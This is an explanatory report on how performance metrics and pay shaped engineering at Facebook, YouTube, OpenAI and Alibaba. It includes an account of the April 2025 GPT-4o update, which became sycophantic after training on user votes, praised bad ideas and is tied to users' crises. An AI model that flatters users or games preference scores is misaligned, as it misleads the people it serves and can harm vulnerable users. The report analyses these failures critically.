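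In July 2025 headquarters halved the quota after branches complained that it took too much time. Some branches treated the memo announcing the change as a rule, and others treated it as a guideline. Nineteen branches switched at once, eight more over the following months, and 15 still enforced the old quota of 200 at the end of the year. This gave Gong and colleagues something close to an experiment, because they could compare employees in branches that had switched with employees who still faced the old quota in the same month. Before the switch, the two groups had followed similar trends, and neither branch size nor earlier AI use predicted when a branch would switch.

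| Monthly outcome per employee | Effect of halving the quota | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −42.9 to −16.9 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −33.1 to −19.0 |
| Other work-related queries | −2.7 | −14.2 to 7.5 |
| Sales (sales staff only) | +7% | 1% to 14% |

Total queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries accounted for about 90% of the drop. Queries with the highest score for relevance to the employee's job rose by 11.5 a month. A manager watching the usage count would have seen a serious decline, although the company had lost few queries that it wanted.

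The average number of work-related queries changed little because two groups of employees moved in opposite directions. Those who had previously landed close to 200 sent about 20 fewer work-related queries a month, while everyone else sent about 14 more. So the old quota had led employees to send some queries that at least looked useful, along with the junk. When Gong and colleagues allowed each branch its own time trend, the average drop in work-related queries grew to 8.7, which was borderline statistically significant.

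The sales result deserves more caution because the more than 500 salespeople it covers work in only eight branches, though it holds up when any one branch is left out. The effect also seems large for its apparent cause. Salespeople sent about 28 fewer repeated or off-task queries a month, which would save less than an hour even at two minutes each. In the study's data, each such query is associated with about 0.025% lower sales, so 28 would account for a difference of only 0.7%. Perhaps the end-of-month rush had disrupted selling in ways that a query count does not capture, or perhaps the true effect is near the bottom of the range. Either way, there is no sign that halving the quota hurt sales. The study doesn't show whether abolishing the quota would have been better still, because it only compares quotas of 200 and 100.

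Amazon's abandoned ranking of staff by AI use carried no fine. It awarded internal badges, according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026), and Amazon had apparently told employees that how much AI they used would not affect their reviews. Several worried that managers were watching anyway, Fortune (2026) reported. Amazon now advises managers to check whether their heaviest AI users are also producing more, according to Osmonbekov's *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (2026). A check like this would have caught much of the waste at the Chinese company in the first month.

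### Why it worked for windshields

These cases cannot show how often performance pay fails, because researchers who study gaming tend to look where they expect to find it. The cases also differ in many ways besides the measure. Still, the successes shared some features that most of the failures lacked.

At Safelite, the measure covered nearly the whole job, because a correctly fitted windshield is most of what the customer and the company want from an installer. Test scores cover less of a teacher's job, but in India the work that raised them also helped in other subjects. A count of new bank accounts is a poor measure of whether customers needed them. Training a chatbot on users' votes is more like the bank's case than Safelite's, since a vote records whether someone liked an answer, not whether the advice was good. Training a model to write code that passes tests is closer to Safelite's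 case, at least when the tests cover most of what the code has to do.

A poor measure is much worse when it is easy to game. An installer who botched a windshield had to do unpaid work, while an office worker could repeat a query in a few seconds. Gaming can be even easier in model training, where a model can become more flattering without any engineer working on flattery or even intending it. Training also usually lacks a point like the 200th query, after which a higher score earns nothing.

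Both successes also had a check that the workers could not easily influence. Safelite traced faults to the installer, and outsiders ran the tests in India. Wells Fargo's check failed partly because bankers could fake a deposit and partly because the managers who saw the results earned bonuses on sales. Models are in some ways easier to check than people, because a company can store every answer a model gives and rerun the same test as often as it likes, while retesting 100 classrooms takes a lot of organizing. But stored records help only if someone reads them. The medical-device company had the full text of every query its staff sent, and headquarters halved the quota without reading any of them.

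## Were social media engineers paid on the engagement their ranking systems maximized?

On October 5, 2021, Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, told a US Senate subcommittee that employees' bonuses depended on the same measure of engagement that Facebook's feed was designed to raise. The company, which renamed itself Meta later that month, has told the Senate that no single metric decides anyone's pay. Both statements could be true. Meta has confirmed that engagement is among the goals of the people who build its apps and that their performance ratings drive their pay, but it has not disclosed how much engagement counts.

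### How Facebook scored a post

Facebook has far more posts to show a person than they will read. For each post, a set of models predicts the probability that the person will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The ranking system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first.

In January 2018 Facebook announced that the feed would favor what it called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. MSI was also a metric, a weighted count of people's interactions. The Wall Street Journal published the point values in September 2021, based on documents that Haugen had copied. A like was worth one point. A reaction, such as an angry face, or a share without text was worth five, and a substantial comment or message was worth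 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

In the Senate hearing transcribed in Rev's *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Testifies on Children & Social Media Use* (2021), Haugen said that a comment could count as "meaningful" under Facebook's metric even if it was bullying or hate speech. She also testified that publishers had changed what they produced. BuzzFeed, for instance, had told Facebook that its most successful content on the site was some of the content it was most ashamed of.

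The dispute over bonuses concerns one part of the ranking formula, called downstream MSI. This was a prediction of the interactions that a post would cause among other people if the person who saw it first passed it on. Suppose the feed has to choose between a friend's vacation photo and a furious post about an election, and that the ranking formula uses the Journal's point values:

| | Vacation photo | Election post |
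|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like (1 point) | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of a reaction (5 points) | 4% | 5% |
| Chance of a substantial comment (30 points) | 2% | 2% |
| Expected points from this person | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Expected points from other people later | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The election post ranks first because it will probably start arguments elsewhere. If Facebook removes the downstream prediction, the photo ranks first instead, by 1.1 points to 0.9. But expected interactions across all users then fall from 1.6 points to 1.2, which lowers MSI. An engineer whose job is to raise MSI has a reason to oppose the change, even if she thinks it would improve the feed.

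### The decision in April 2020

Haugen told the senators that Facebook had a list of "soft interventions", changes that would slow the spread of posts without deleting anything or banning anyone. One was to remove downstream MSI. She said documents she had given Congress showed that Zuckerberg was presented with these options directly. In April 2020 he decided not to remove downstream MSI, even just in countries at risk of violence, if doing so had any effect on the overall MSI metric.

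Haugen and Jeff Horwitz, the Journal reporter who worked with her, had read about a hundred pages on how downstream MSI spread hate speech, misinformation and violent content, and they struggled to understand the decision when they read the minutes. Their best theory was that people's bonuses were tied to MSI, and that if it fell, "a bunch of people weren't going to get their bonuses". Haugen stressed that this was "just our interpretation".

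She had notes from the briefing as evidence of the decision, but only a theory about the motive. In that answer she did not name a bonus plan, a team or an amount. She had worked on misinformation and then counterespionage, not on ranking the feed, although as a product manager at Facebook she would have known something about how the company set goals and reviewed people.

The same testimony contains other explanations. Haugen agreed with Senator Maria Cantwell's suggestion that a lower MSI meant less money for the company, and she described Facebook as so driven by numbers that "the metrics make the decision". Zuckerberg may have protected MSI because he thought it measured something valuable, or because it brought in advertising revenue. He has for years taken a salary of $1 and no bonus himself. Haugen's theory was that he worried about other employees' bonuses, because people stay at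 a company or leave it depending on what they earn.

Another problem with the theory is that if bonuses had been the only obstacle, Zuckerberg could have told managers to lower their MSI goals by however much the change would reduce MSI, and nobody would have lost money.

Facebook did limit its use of MSI in some cases. Haugen testified that in the summer of 2020 it turned off downstream MSI for posts that its systems identified as being about health or civic affairs. She thought this did little good because the systems missed 80% to 90% of this sensitive content.

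The April decision is good evidence that MSI was an important company goal, but that is the third and weakest grade of evidence. Haugen's remark about bonuses suggests a review criterion or even a pay formula, but she offered it as part of a theory, so it cannot establish either.

### What Facebook answered

Zuckerberg replied the same day in a note to employees, which he also posted publicly. He rejected the idea that Facebook put profit before safety, and argued that advertisers did not want their ads next to angry content. He also pointed out that Facebook had introduced MSI knowing that people would spend less time on the site. These arguments about profit don't answer the claim about bonuses, because a company can give up some revenue to adopt a metric and then pay its staff to raise it.

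Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of content policy, had made a similar case to another Senate subcommittee in April 2021, testifying that pursuing short-term engagement was not in the company's long-term interest. Tristan Harris, a former Google designer who campaigns against products built to hold people's attention, testified at the same hearing. He said that Facebook no longer judged teams by time spent, but still relied on the number of sessions (separate visits to the site) and on growth in users active in the past seven days. He added that Facebook had briefly tried to set teams social-impact goals that did not depend on engagement, and then given up.

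In written follow-up questions, Senator Chris Coons asked the company to list the metrics it used to set goals for its product teams, the News Feed team in particular, "for purposes of performance and pay". Meta (2023) answered almost two years after the hearing. It wrote that managers give each person a performance rating, which "drives compensation", and that the whole process "is holistic and does not turn on any single goal or metric". It said that people who develop its apps have many goals, including safety, security, engagement and the prevalence of objectionable content, and that it would not consider a team successful if it increased engagement but also increased problematic content.

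Meta gave no list of metrics. Coons asked whether Harris was right about sessions and weekly users, and whether Meta considered measures of harm when deciding pay for any of its teams. Meta referred him to the same answer both times.

Meta's answer was meant to reassure the Senate, but it is also the best evidence that engagement affected pay, because in it the employer itself lists engagement among the goals and confirms that ratings drive pay. Engagement is therefore a documented review criterion, the second grade of evidence. We still can't calculate the strength of the incentive, because Meta gave no weights.

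When engineers have several goals, some can influence their work more than others. Coons asked who decides when a headline metric conflicts with a measure of harm, and Meta replied only that safety and security were an important part of its assessment. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, engineers would put most effort into whatever their reviewers can measure best. A/B tests can detect a rise in comments within days but may never detect damage to a teenager's self-esteem.

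Meta measured harm by prevalence, the share of all views that go to posts that break the company's rules. In the third quarter of 2022, prevalence was about 0.02% for hate speech, or two views in every 10,000. A team could have a goal for prevalence too, but prevalence leaves out a lot of what people experience as harm. The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* reports that when Meta asked 13- to 15-year-olds in 2021 about a single week on Instagram, 27% said they had witnessed bullying and 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances. These figures don't contradict the prevalence figure, because they measure different things, but an engineer could have met every prevalence goal without making most of those teenagers better off.

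### A bonus for social progress and a rating for engagement

By April 2020, the company-wide factor in Facebook's bonus plan no longer included user growth and sharing. The 2019 change had replaced them with broader goals, such as progress on major social problems. If Haugen meant that the company-wide factor included MSI, the published plan does not support her. But the plan also had a factor for individual performance, which MSI could easily have affected.

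A hypothetical example shows how the two could coexist. An engineer on Facebook's feed team has a target bonus of $24,000, which the company multiplies by one factor for its own performance and another for hers. Suppose the team keeps downstream MSI and meets its MSI goal, and she gets a good rating, worth a factor of 1.25. If the company factor is 1, her bonus is $30,000.

Suppose the team removes downstream MSI and misses its goal, so her own factor is only 1. The board raises the company factor to 1.05 because it is pleased with the safer feed. Her bonus is then $25,200, so she loses $4,800 by doing what the new company-wide factor was supposed to encourage.

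Even that example overstates the incentive from the company-wide factor. One team among tens of thousands of employees would be unlikely to move the factor by as much as 5%, and she would benefit from everyone else's good work whatever she did. Her individual rating depends much more on her own work.

The older plan seems less dangerous than it sounds for the same reason. Its company factor included user growth, which a single engineer could hardly change either. The plan gave all staff a shared interest in growth, which may have affected what they argued for in meetings, but it gave each of them only a small financial reason to release a particular change. It probably mattered more for senior executives, who could set the direction of the whole company.

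So Meta could truthfully describe its reviews as holistic while feed engineers correctly believed that losing MSI would cost them money, though neither account is proven. The feed team's written goals from early 2020 and a few of its members' reviews would show whether MSI affected their pay in this way.

Haugen also said that Facebook separated the people responsible for growth from those who studied the harm, and that the two groups did not mix much. As a result, she said, new growth projects regularly undid safety measures that other teams had fought hard for. This could happen even with modest bonuses, because a team with an engagement goal and a team with a harm-reduction goal can each earn a good rating while undoing the other's work.

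### YouTube's billion hours

In 2012 YouTube set its staff an engagement goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the level at the time. It reached the goal in October 2016. Christos Goodrow, the engineer who led the effort, described it in a chapter of *Measure What Matters*, a 2018 book on goal-setting by the investor John Doerr.

In the same year that it set the target, YouTube changed its recommendations to favor watch time over clicks. If one video has a 10% chance of a click and holds the average viewer for two minutes, and another has a 4% chance and holds viewers for ten, ranking by clicks favors the first. Ranking by expected watch time favors the second, which averages 0.4 minutes each time it is recommended, compared with 0.2 for the first. YouTube meant the change to hurt videos with misleading titles, which people click on and then abandon,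 and it accepted an immediate 20% drop in views. In 2016 three of its engineers, Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin, published a paper describing a ranking model that YouTube had trained to predict expected watch time.

YouTube trained a model on watch time and gave its staff a goal for watch time. This is closer to a shared metric than anything in the public record on MSI, but a team goal is not a pay formula. Doerr's book argues that companies should keep such goals separate from pay, because people whose bonuses depend on a target will choose an easy one. Google, which owns YouTube, gives similar advice in its public guidance on goal-setting. This is some reason to doubt that engineers would have lost their bonuses if they had missed the billion-hour goal, although their managers surely noticed who had helped.

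YouTube sometimes accepted lower watch time. Goodrow recalled that when it stopped recommending trashy, tabloid-style videos, the change had reduced watch time by half a percent after three weeks. The team kept the change because it was better for viewers. After three months, watch time had recovered and increased.

The story comes from the man who ran the project, in a book about the benefits of ambitious goals. Watch time eventually recovered, and a permanent loss would have been a harder test. Still, a team with more than four years to reach its goal could wait out three bad weeks, or even three bad months, while an engineer whose review was due in the third week would have had to report a decline.

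Goodrow defended the goal before a Los Angeles jury in February 2026, in the first of the year's trials over whether social media harms children. The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026) reports that he described endless scrolling as a failure of the recommendation software, because people should find what they want as quickly as possible. He agreed that children should not lose sleep over YouTube, and said it offered viewing timers and break reminders for that reason. The court also heard that his pay rises with the company's share price, and saw documents that treated engagement as a performance priority, but neither shows a pay formula based on watch time.

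### What the 2026 trials brought out

The trials made many of Meta's internal documents public, and a good number of them concern time spent. In a 2015 email, Zuckerberg set a goal of increasing it by 12%. A 2016 email listed "teen time spent" as Instagram's overall company goal. Tech Oversight (2025), a campaign group that has summarized unsealed court filings, quotes Zuckerberg as wanting it to be the top goal for 2017. According to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026), other documents set goals for increasing the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, which does not allow anyone under 13.

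Zuckerberg told the Los Angeles jury that the company had stopped setting its teams goals for increasing time spent because he no longer thought it was the best approach, Fortune (2026) reported. Mark Lanier, the plaintiff's lawyer, then showed the jury "milestones" from after that change, in which daily use of Instagram rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. The Daily Journal reported that Lanier contrasted these with Zuckerberg's earlier statement to Congress that he did not give the Instagram team goals for increasing time. Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for whether people found the app valuable.

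A milestone could be a forecast for the finance department or a target for a product team. Which it is depends on what happens to a manager who falls short, and the number 46 doesn't show that. Zuckerberg was also talking about time. Harris said in 2021 that Facebook had stopped measuring its teams on time spent but still measured them on sessions and weekly users. If Harris was right, Zuckerberg's statement is accurate and Meta's engineers still had engagement goals.

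All of these documents are evidence of company or team goals, the third grade. None of the passages quoted from them in court gives a rule for anyone's pay. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had to discuss his own pay. *Instagram boss reveals he's paid $900K per year* (Munis, 2026) reports that he receives stock worth tens of millions of dollars in addition to that amount. As with Goodrow, the stock gives him a strong interest in Instagram's success without specifying a metric.

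The most direct testimony about staff came from Arturo Béjar, the first witness when California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland in August. Béjar was an engineering director at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a safety contractor from 2019 to 2021. He told the jury that performance reviews and pay for people on user-facing products mostly depended on how many users those products had and how long those users stayed. "In that context, safety was an afterthought," he said (Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies*).

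Béjar's testimony is better evidence than Haugen's remark because he described how the company worked under oath and had been a senior engineering manager there. It is evidence of a review criterion and goes beyond Meta's account, in which engagement was one goal among several. The news reports don't make clear which years he meant. He was a director when, as Zuckerberg admits, teams had goals for time spent, but as a contractor after 2019 he would have had a less direct view of employees' reviews. He was also testifying for the states suing Meta, and Meta had not yet begun to cross-examine him when he made the claim.

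He told the jury, for example, that Meta was very good at finding fake accounts but had "no goals, no metrics" for checking the ages of children it suspected were under 13. If so, an engineer who found and removed thousands of these children would have reduced Instagram's user count and had no metric to cite in her performance review.

Meta denied the states' allegations, and its lawyers told the court that the evidence would show its commitment to safety. No court has ruled on how it pays its engineers, because the cases turned on other questions:

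- In Los Angeles, the jury found Meta and YouTube liable in March for harming the young woman's mental health, and a judge later refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, as reported in Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.
- In New Mexico, a jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and ordered it to pay $375 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta ordered to pay $375 million in major child safety trial* (2026). A further order in August brought the total to $942 million.
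- A school district in Kentucky settled with Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap before its trial could begin, on terms that Fortune (2026) says they did not disclose.
- In Oakland, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general little more than a week into the trial. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, of which about $5 billion depends on whether its competitors accept similar obligations, and admitted no wrongdoing.

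*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Oakland agreement requires Meta to limit teenagers' use at night and their total time each day, hide like counts from them by default and offer them a chronological feed. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, data and internal documents to check that it complies. None of the terms the article describes affects how Meta reviews or pays the people who build its apps. The limits may still change what those people can achieve, since they cannot increase a teenager's time on an app once the teenager has reached the daily cap.

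## Do chatbot companies reward staff for usage and retention?

Much more is publicly known about what chatbot companies measure than about what they reward staff for. OpenAI has given its employees a goal for ChatGPT's daily users, and in April 2025 it released a model partly because people came back to it more often. But neither press investigations into OpenAI nor the company's own accounts describe a bonus formula or promotion rule based on usage, and neither does the reporting on xAI. Alibaba denied a rumor that its model researchers would be held accountable for the number of daily users.

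### How OpenAI came to count its users

Nick Turley, who joined OpenAI in 2022 and later became head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. This was controversial because researchers had until then wanted their demonstrations to impress people and saw no reason to count users. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

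The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI staff could see ChatGPT's daily users on internal dashboards (article reposted in Low (2025), *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*). The company closely tracked how much GPT-4o contributed to that number and touted the figures to employees at company meetings and on Slack. Praise in front of colleagues is a kind of reward, and an engineer who had raised a number on the dashboard would surely mention it in a performance review. The article does not describe how reviewers treated such claims.

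GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to a training method that OpenAI called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side, and OpenAI trained the model on a distilled record of which ones they preferred. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily this way hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but people who compared them with other models loved them. Some employees warned that overusing these preference signals could make the model unsafe. Engineers kept using them in later updates because GPT-4o had done so well with users.

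OpenAI also judged its models with side-by-side comparisons and summarized the results in a metric called the "win rate". A person who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that once a model has learned to match users' preferences in these comparisons, a company can "max out the score". No published account shows that OpenAI also judged its engineers by the win rate, which would make it a shared metric in the strict sense.

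### The April 2025 update, step by step

An update to GPT-4o usually combined many small changes that engineers had tested separately. For the April 2025 update, they had changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the model's data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. They combined these changes into many candidate versions, and the one called HH did best in the A/B test.

Before a release, OpenAI also asked experienced staff to talk with the model and judge its behavior, a step it called a "vibe check". The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy.

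OpenAI describes a vaguer warning. It says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests, but some expert testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and some said its behavior "felt" slightly off. Both versions could be true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but left the word out of its formal findings. The difference matters because it is more forgivable for executives to overrule a vague unease than a specific diagnosis.

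No other part of the process was likely to catch the problem. OpenAI had no sycophancy test for models awaiting release, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

OpenAI says the update had good test results, and it had to decide whether to withhold it "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

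The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained HH partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and then looked at votes again in its A/B test. A model trained to win votes will probably win them in a test too, even if its advice hasn't improved. Flattery could also raise return visits, which were measured separately. The Model Behavior team's opinion was the only evidence against HH that did not depend on what users enjoyed.

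The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. Users complained at once. When one jokingly proposed a cafe that served soggy cereal, the chatbot answered that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, to limit the damage, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The teams that investigated concluded that they had weighted the exchanges users liked too heavily in training.

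The rollback restored a late-March version, known internally as GG, that was also somewhat sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until August.

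Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. We can't tell from these cases how many of the crises would have happened anyway, and OpenAI and others consider that an open question. HH is unlikely to explain most of the crises, because it was available for only a few days and people spent far longer with the versions that OpenAI kept.

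### Which number did which job

OpenAI used different measures for training, for choosing a version and for setting company goals, although some of them served more than one purpose.

| Metric | What OpenAI used it for | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes | Training the April update; comparing versions in A/B tests | Whether someone liked one answer |
| Side-by-side preferences | Training GPT-4o; comparing versions in A/B tests | Which of two answers someone liked better |
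| Return rate | Comparing versions in A/B tests | Whether a person came back |
| Daily active users | Company goals and internal dashboards | How many people used ChatGPT that day |

A chatbot's daily user count depends partly on how often each user returns. Suppose a chatbot has 70 million weekly users, who open it on two days a week on average. Then 20 million people use it on an average day. The company can raise that number by 5%, to 21 million, by attracting 3.5 million more weekly users with the same habits, or by getting each existing user to come back on one extra day every ten weeks. A slightly more inviting model might achieve the second without users noticing a change in their own behavior.

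Votes have no such link to daily users. Somebody who sends 100 messages a day counts as one daily user, the same as somebody who sends two, but has fifty times as many chances to vote. Unless OpenAI corrects for this, training on votes gives the most weight to the tastes of the heaviest users, who fared worst in OpenAI's study of well-being.

At OpenAI the two measures nevertheless seem to have moved together. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that training on user signals significantly raised engagement on dashboards that tracked daily users. One person who had worked on the model called the increase "like a 'wow' bump". Conversely, engagement fell when OpenAI made ChatGPT less sycophantic after the spring of 2025, according to Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025).

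Neither article gives the size of the effect, and ChatGPT's usage also depended on its rivals. Google's Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to 650 million in October, while ChatGPT's usage leveled off. Still, if both accounts are right, an engineer who fixed the flattery could expect to lose both votes and daily users, so a bonus based on either would have discouraged the fix.

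A bonus based on daily users over a whole year might not have helped either, because flattery seems to drive people away only when it is extreme. The most vocal users hated HH and complained within hours. GG was also sycophantic, but it had been the default for about a month without a comparable backlash, and some people became deeply attached to GPT-4o. User backlash was therefore a poor safeguard, since it came only when the flattery was bad enough to embarrass people.

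### The push for growth

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back on delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, who tested it with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Many users found GPT-5 cold, and Altman soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

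In October, Turley declared a "code orange", an internal alarm, and told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He wrote that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to the memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI had declared another code orange in the spring to deal with sycophancy.

Staff could work toward the 5% goal without bringing the flattery back. A faster or more reliable chatbot could also attract people, and Fidji Simo, who leads OpenAI's products, wanted ChatGPT to be both. But Turley had said that part of the problem was the safer model's failure to connect with users. Staff who read that could reasonably conclude that they should change the model's personality.

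In his "code red" memo in December, Altman went further by telling staff how to change the model. The top priority was to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. He also called for more personalization, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations and match a person's tone. He wanted to pause side projects, such as the video generator Sora, for eight weeks. The new priority therefore directly affected the work of people on those projects, whether or not it affected their bonuses.

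According to Schechner and colleagues, Altman believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of these signals and could now benefit from them. The company said it had adjusted its training to limit the influence of user feedback, and that it balanced this feedback with expert review and safety systems. These measures may well be enough, but OpenAI has not published how much weight it gives to each.

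The memo is the closest thing to a shared metric in the public record on OpenAI, since it gave employees and the training process the same aim. It still shows only a company goal, which is the third grade of evidence. Ignoring the chief executive's first priority would presumably have hurt an engineer's performance review, but nobody has published a review or a set of criteria that shows this.

OpenAI has also made decisions that upset some devoted users. It was due to retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, despite protests from users who felt that GPT-5.2 lacked its warmth. Fortune (2026) attributed the difference partly to guardrails that OpenAI had added to discourage the kind of relationship these users had formed. OpenAI said that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day, or about 100,000 people by Fortune's estimate. Even if all of them had left, the loss would have been a fiftieth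 of the increase that Turley had asked for in October. The retirement is therefore weak evidence about what OpenAI would do if a correction threatened 5% of its daily users.

### What OpenAI says it is aiming for

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. The October goal does not contradict the post, but asking the whole company to raise a number by a deadline goes further than tracking it.

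Giving up time spent as a target removes one obvious reason to prolong conversations, but the return rate still doesn't separate useful visits from unhealthy ones. Suppose one person asks ChatGPT for help with a spreadsheet every morning and leaves after three minutes, while another spends four hours every night asking for reassurance that a conspiracy is real. The return rate counts them the same because both come back daily. Time spent would distinguish them, so it is a useful warning sign even though it is a bad target. OpenAI appears to use it this way to some extent, since ChatGPT now encourages people to take breaks during long sessions.

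A better long-term measure would help. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it collected and used feedback. But a person who depends on a flattering chatbot may stay satisfied with it for a long time. Measuring long-term satisfaction would also take months, while Turley's goal had a December deadline.

After the April update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testers and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. In October it reported that changes to GPT-5 had led to a 65% drop in the rate of responses that did not fully follow its mental health guidance. OpenAI's two accounts of the April update don't mention how it judges or pays the employees who train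 its models, so it's unclear whether someone who delayed a popular release would be penalized.

### What former staff and families have said

Some of OpenAI's staff worried about attachment to chatbots before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 the company sold access to its language model to Replika, an app that let people create AI friends. Many users fell in love with theirs. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's employees argued over whether to allow this, and the two companies later stopped working together. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky and that some of the harm had been foreseen.

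Krueger's account is evidence that OpenAI had people who understood the danger. It says nothing about whether others earned more by ignoring it.

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, the week the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She had spent two years there as a researcher, helping to shape how it built and priced its models. In an essay for The New York Times, republished by DT Next, she compared OpenAI to Facebook and warned that advertising would give it strong incentives to override its own rules. She also wrote that OpenAI "already optimises for daily active users anyway", and that it probably does so by making the model more flattering.

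Hitzig introduced that sentence with the words "it has been reported", so she was repeating what journalists had published, not disclosing inside information. She did not describe a pay rule. Her argument about advertising is more useful here, since it draws on work she knew. A free user who gets a quick answer uses OpenAI's computing power and may never subscribe. Once the company shows advertisements, it can earn money from each extra visit, so the number of daily users predicts revenue better and becomes a more tempting goal to set for staff. OpenAI's principles forbid it to optimize engagement "solely" to earn more from advertisements. That wording still permits quite a lot, because the company can usually give another reason for wanting people to come back.

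Platformer's columnist argued in December 2025 that advocates of growth and engagement were increasingly winning arguments inside OpenAI. He discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic. His examples are product decisions, such as releasing Sora as an endless video feed, and none concerns performance reviews.

Families of ChatGPT users who killed themselves or became delusional have sued OpenAI, accusing it of putting engagement ahead of safety with GPT-4o. By late November 2025 the company faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. The allegations concern OpenAI's priorities, and a court could accept them without learning how the company pays anyone. The lawsuits could still produce good evidence about pay, because the families' lawyers could ask for OpenAI's staff review criteria. In the social media trials, much of the best evidence on Meta's goals came from internal documents that the company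 would never have chosen to publish.

### The rumor about Qwen

The most specific claim that a company planned to judge AI researchers on usage is about Alibaba, the Chinese technology group whose Qwen models are among the world's most popular open-source models. In early March 2026, Qwen's technical lead, Lin Junyang, announced his resignation, and several colleagues left at about the same time. *Shockwaves at Alibaba Qwen* (Feng, 2026) lists four explanations then circulating online. One was that Alibaba had begun to push consumer metrics, such as daily active users, onto the teams that train its base models. Feng called this a rumor and warned that some details were hard to verify.

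Alibaba denied within days that it had ever assessed its base model team on commercial metrics such as daily active users, according to Li (2026) in *Alibaba steps up focus on Qwen LLM*. The denial is clear about the past, but it does not rule out a plan to do so in the future or cover the people who build the Qwen app.

Journalists who spoke to people inside the company found other reasons for the departures:

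- Cheng, in *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*, describes an emergency meeting at which staff questioned executives about a reorganization, a senior hire from Google DeepMind, the plans for future models and a shortage of computing power. The account mentions no complaint about daily users.
- An insider told Lu (2026), in *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says*, that Lin's exit was closely tied to Alibaba's practice of setting teams to compete on the same project.
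- Financial Times' *China’s Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI* reports that senior managers had pressed Lin over the cost of training models that the company gave away. A person familiar with Alibaba's strategy said that Lin's team had been "too focused on benchmark rankings and open source".

The pressure in these accounts came from revenue, internal rivalry and scarce resources. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* (2026) suggests that Alibaba may previously have judged its Qwen team by how often people downloaded its models and built new ones from them. That is an analyst's guess, and such a metric would measure use by developers rather than chatbot users.

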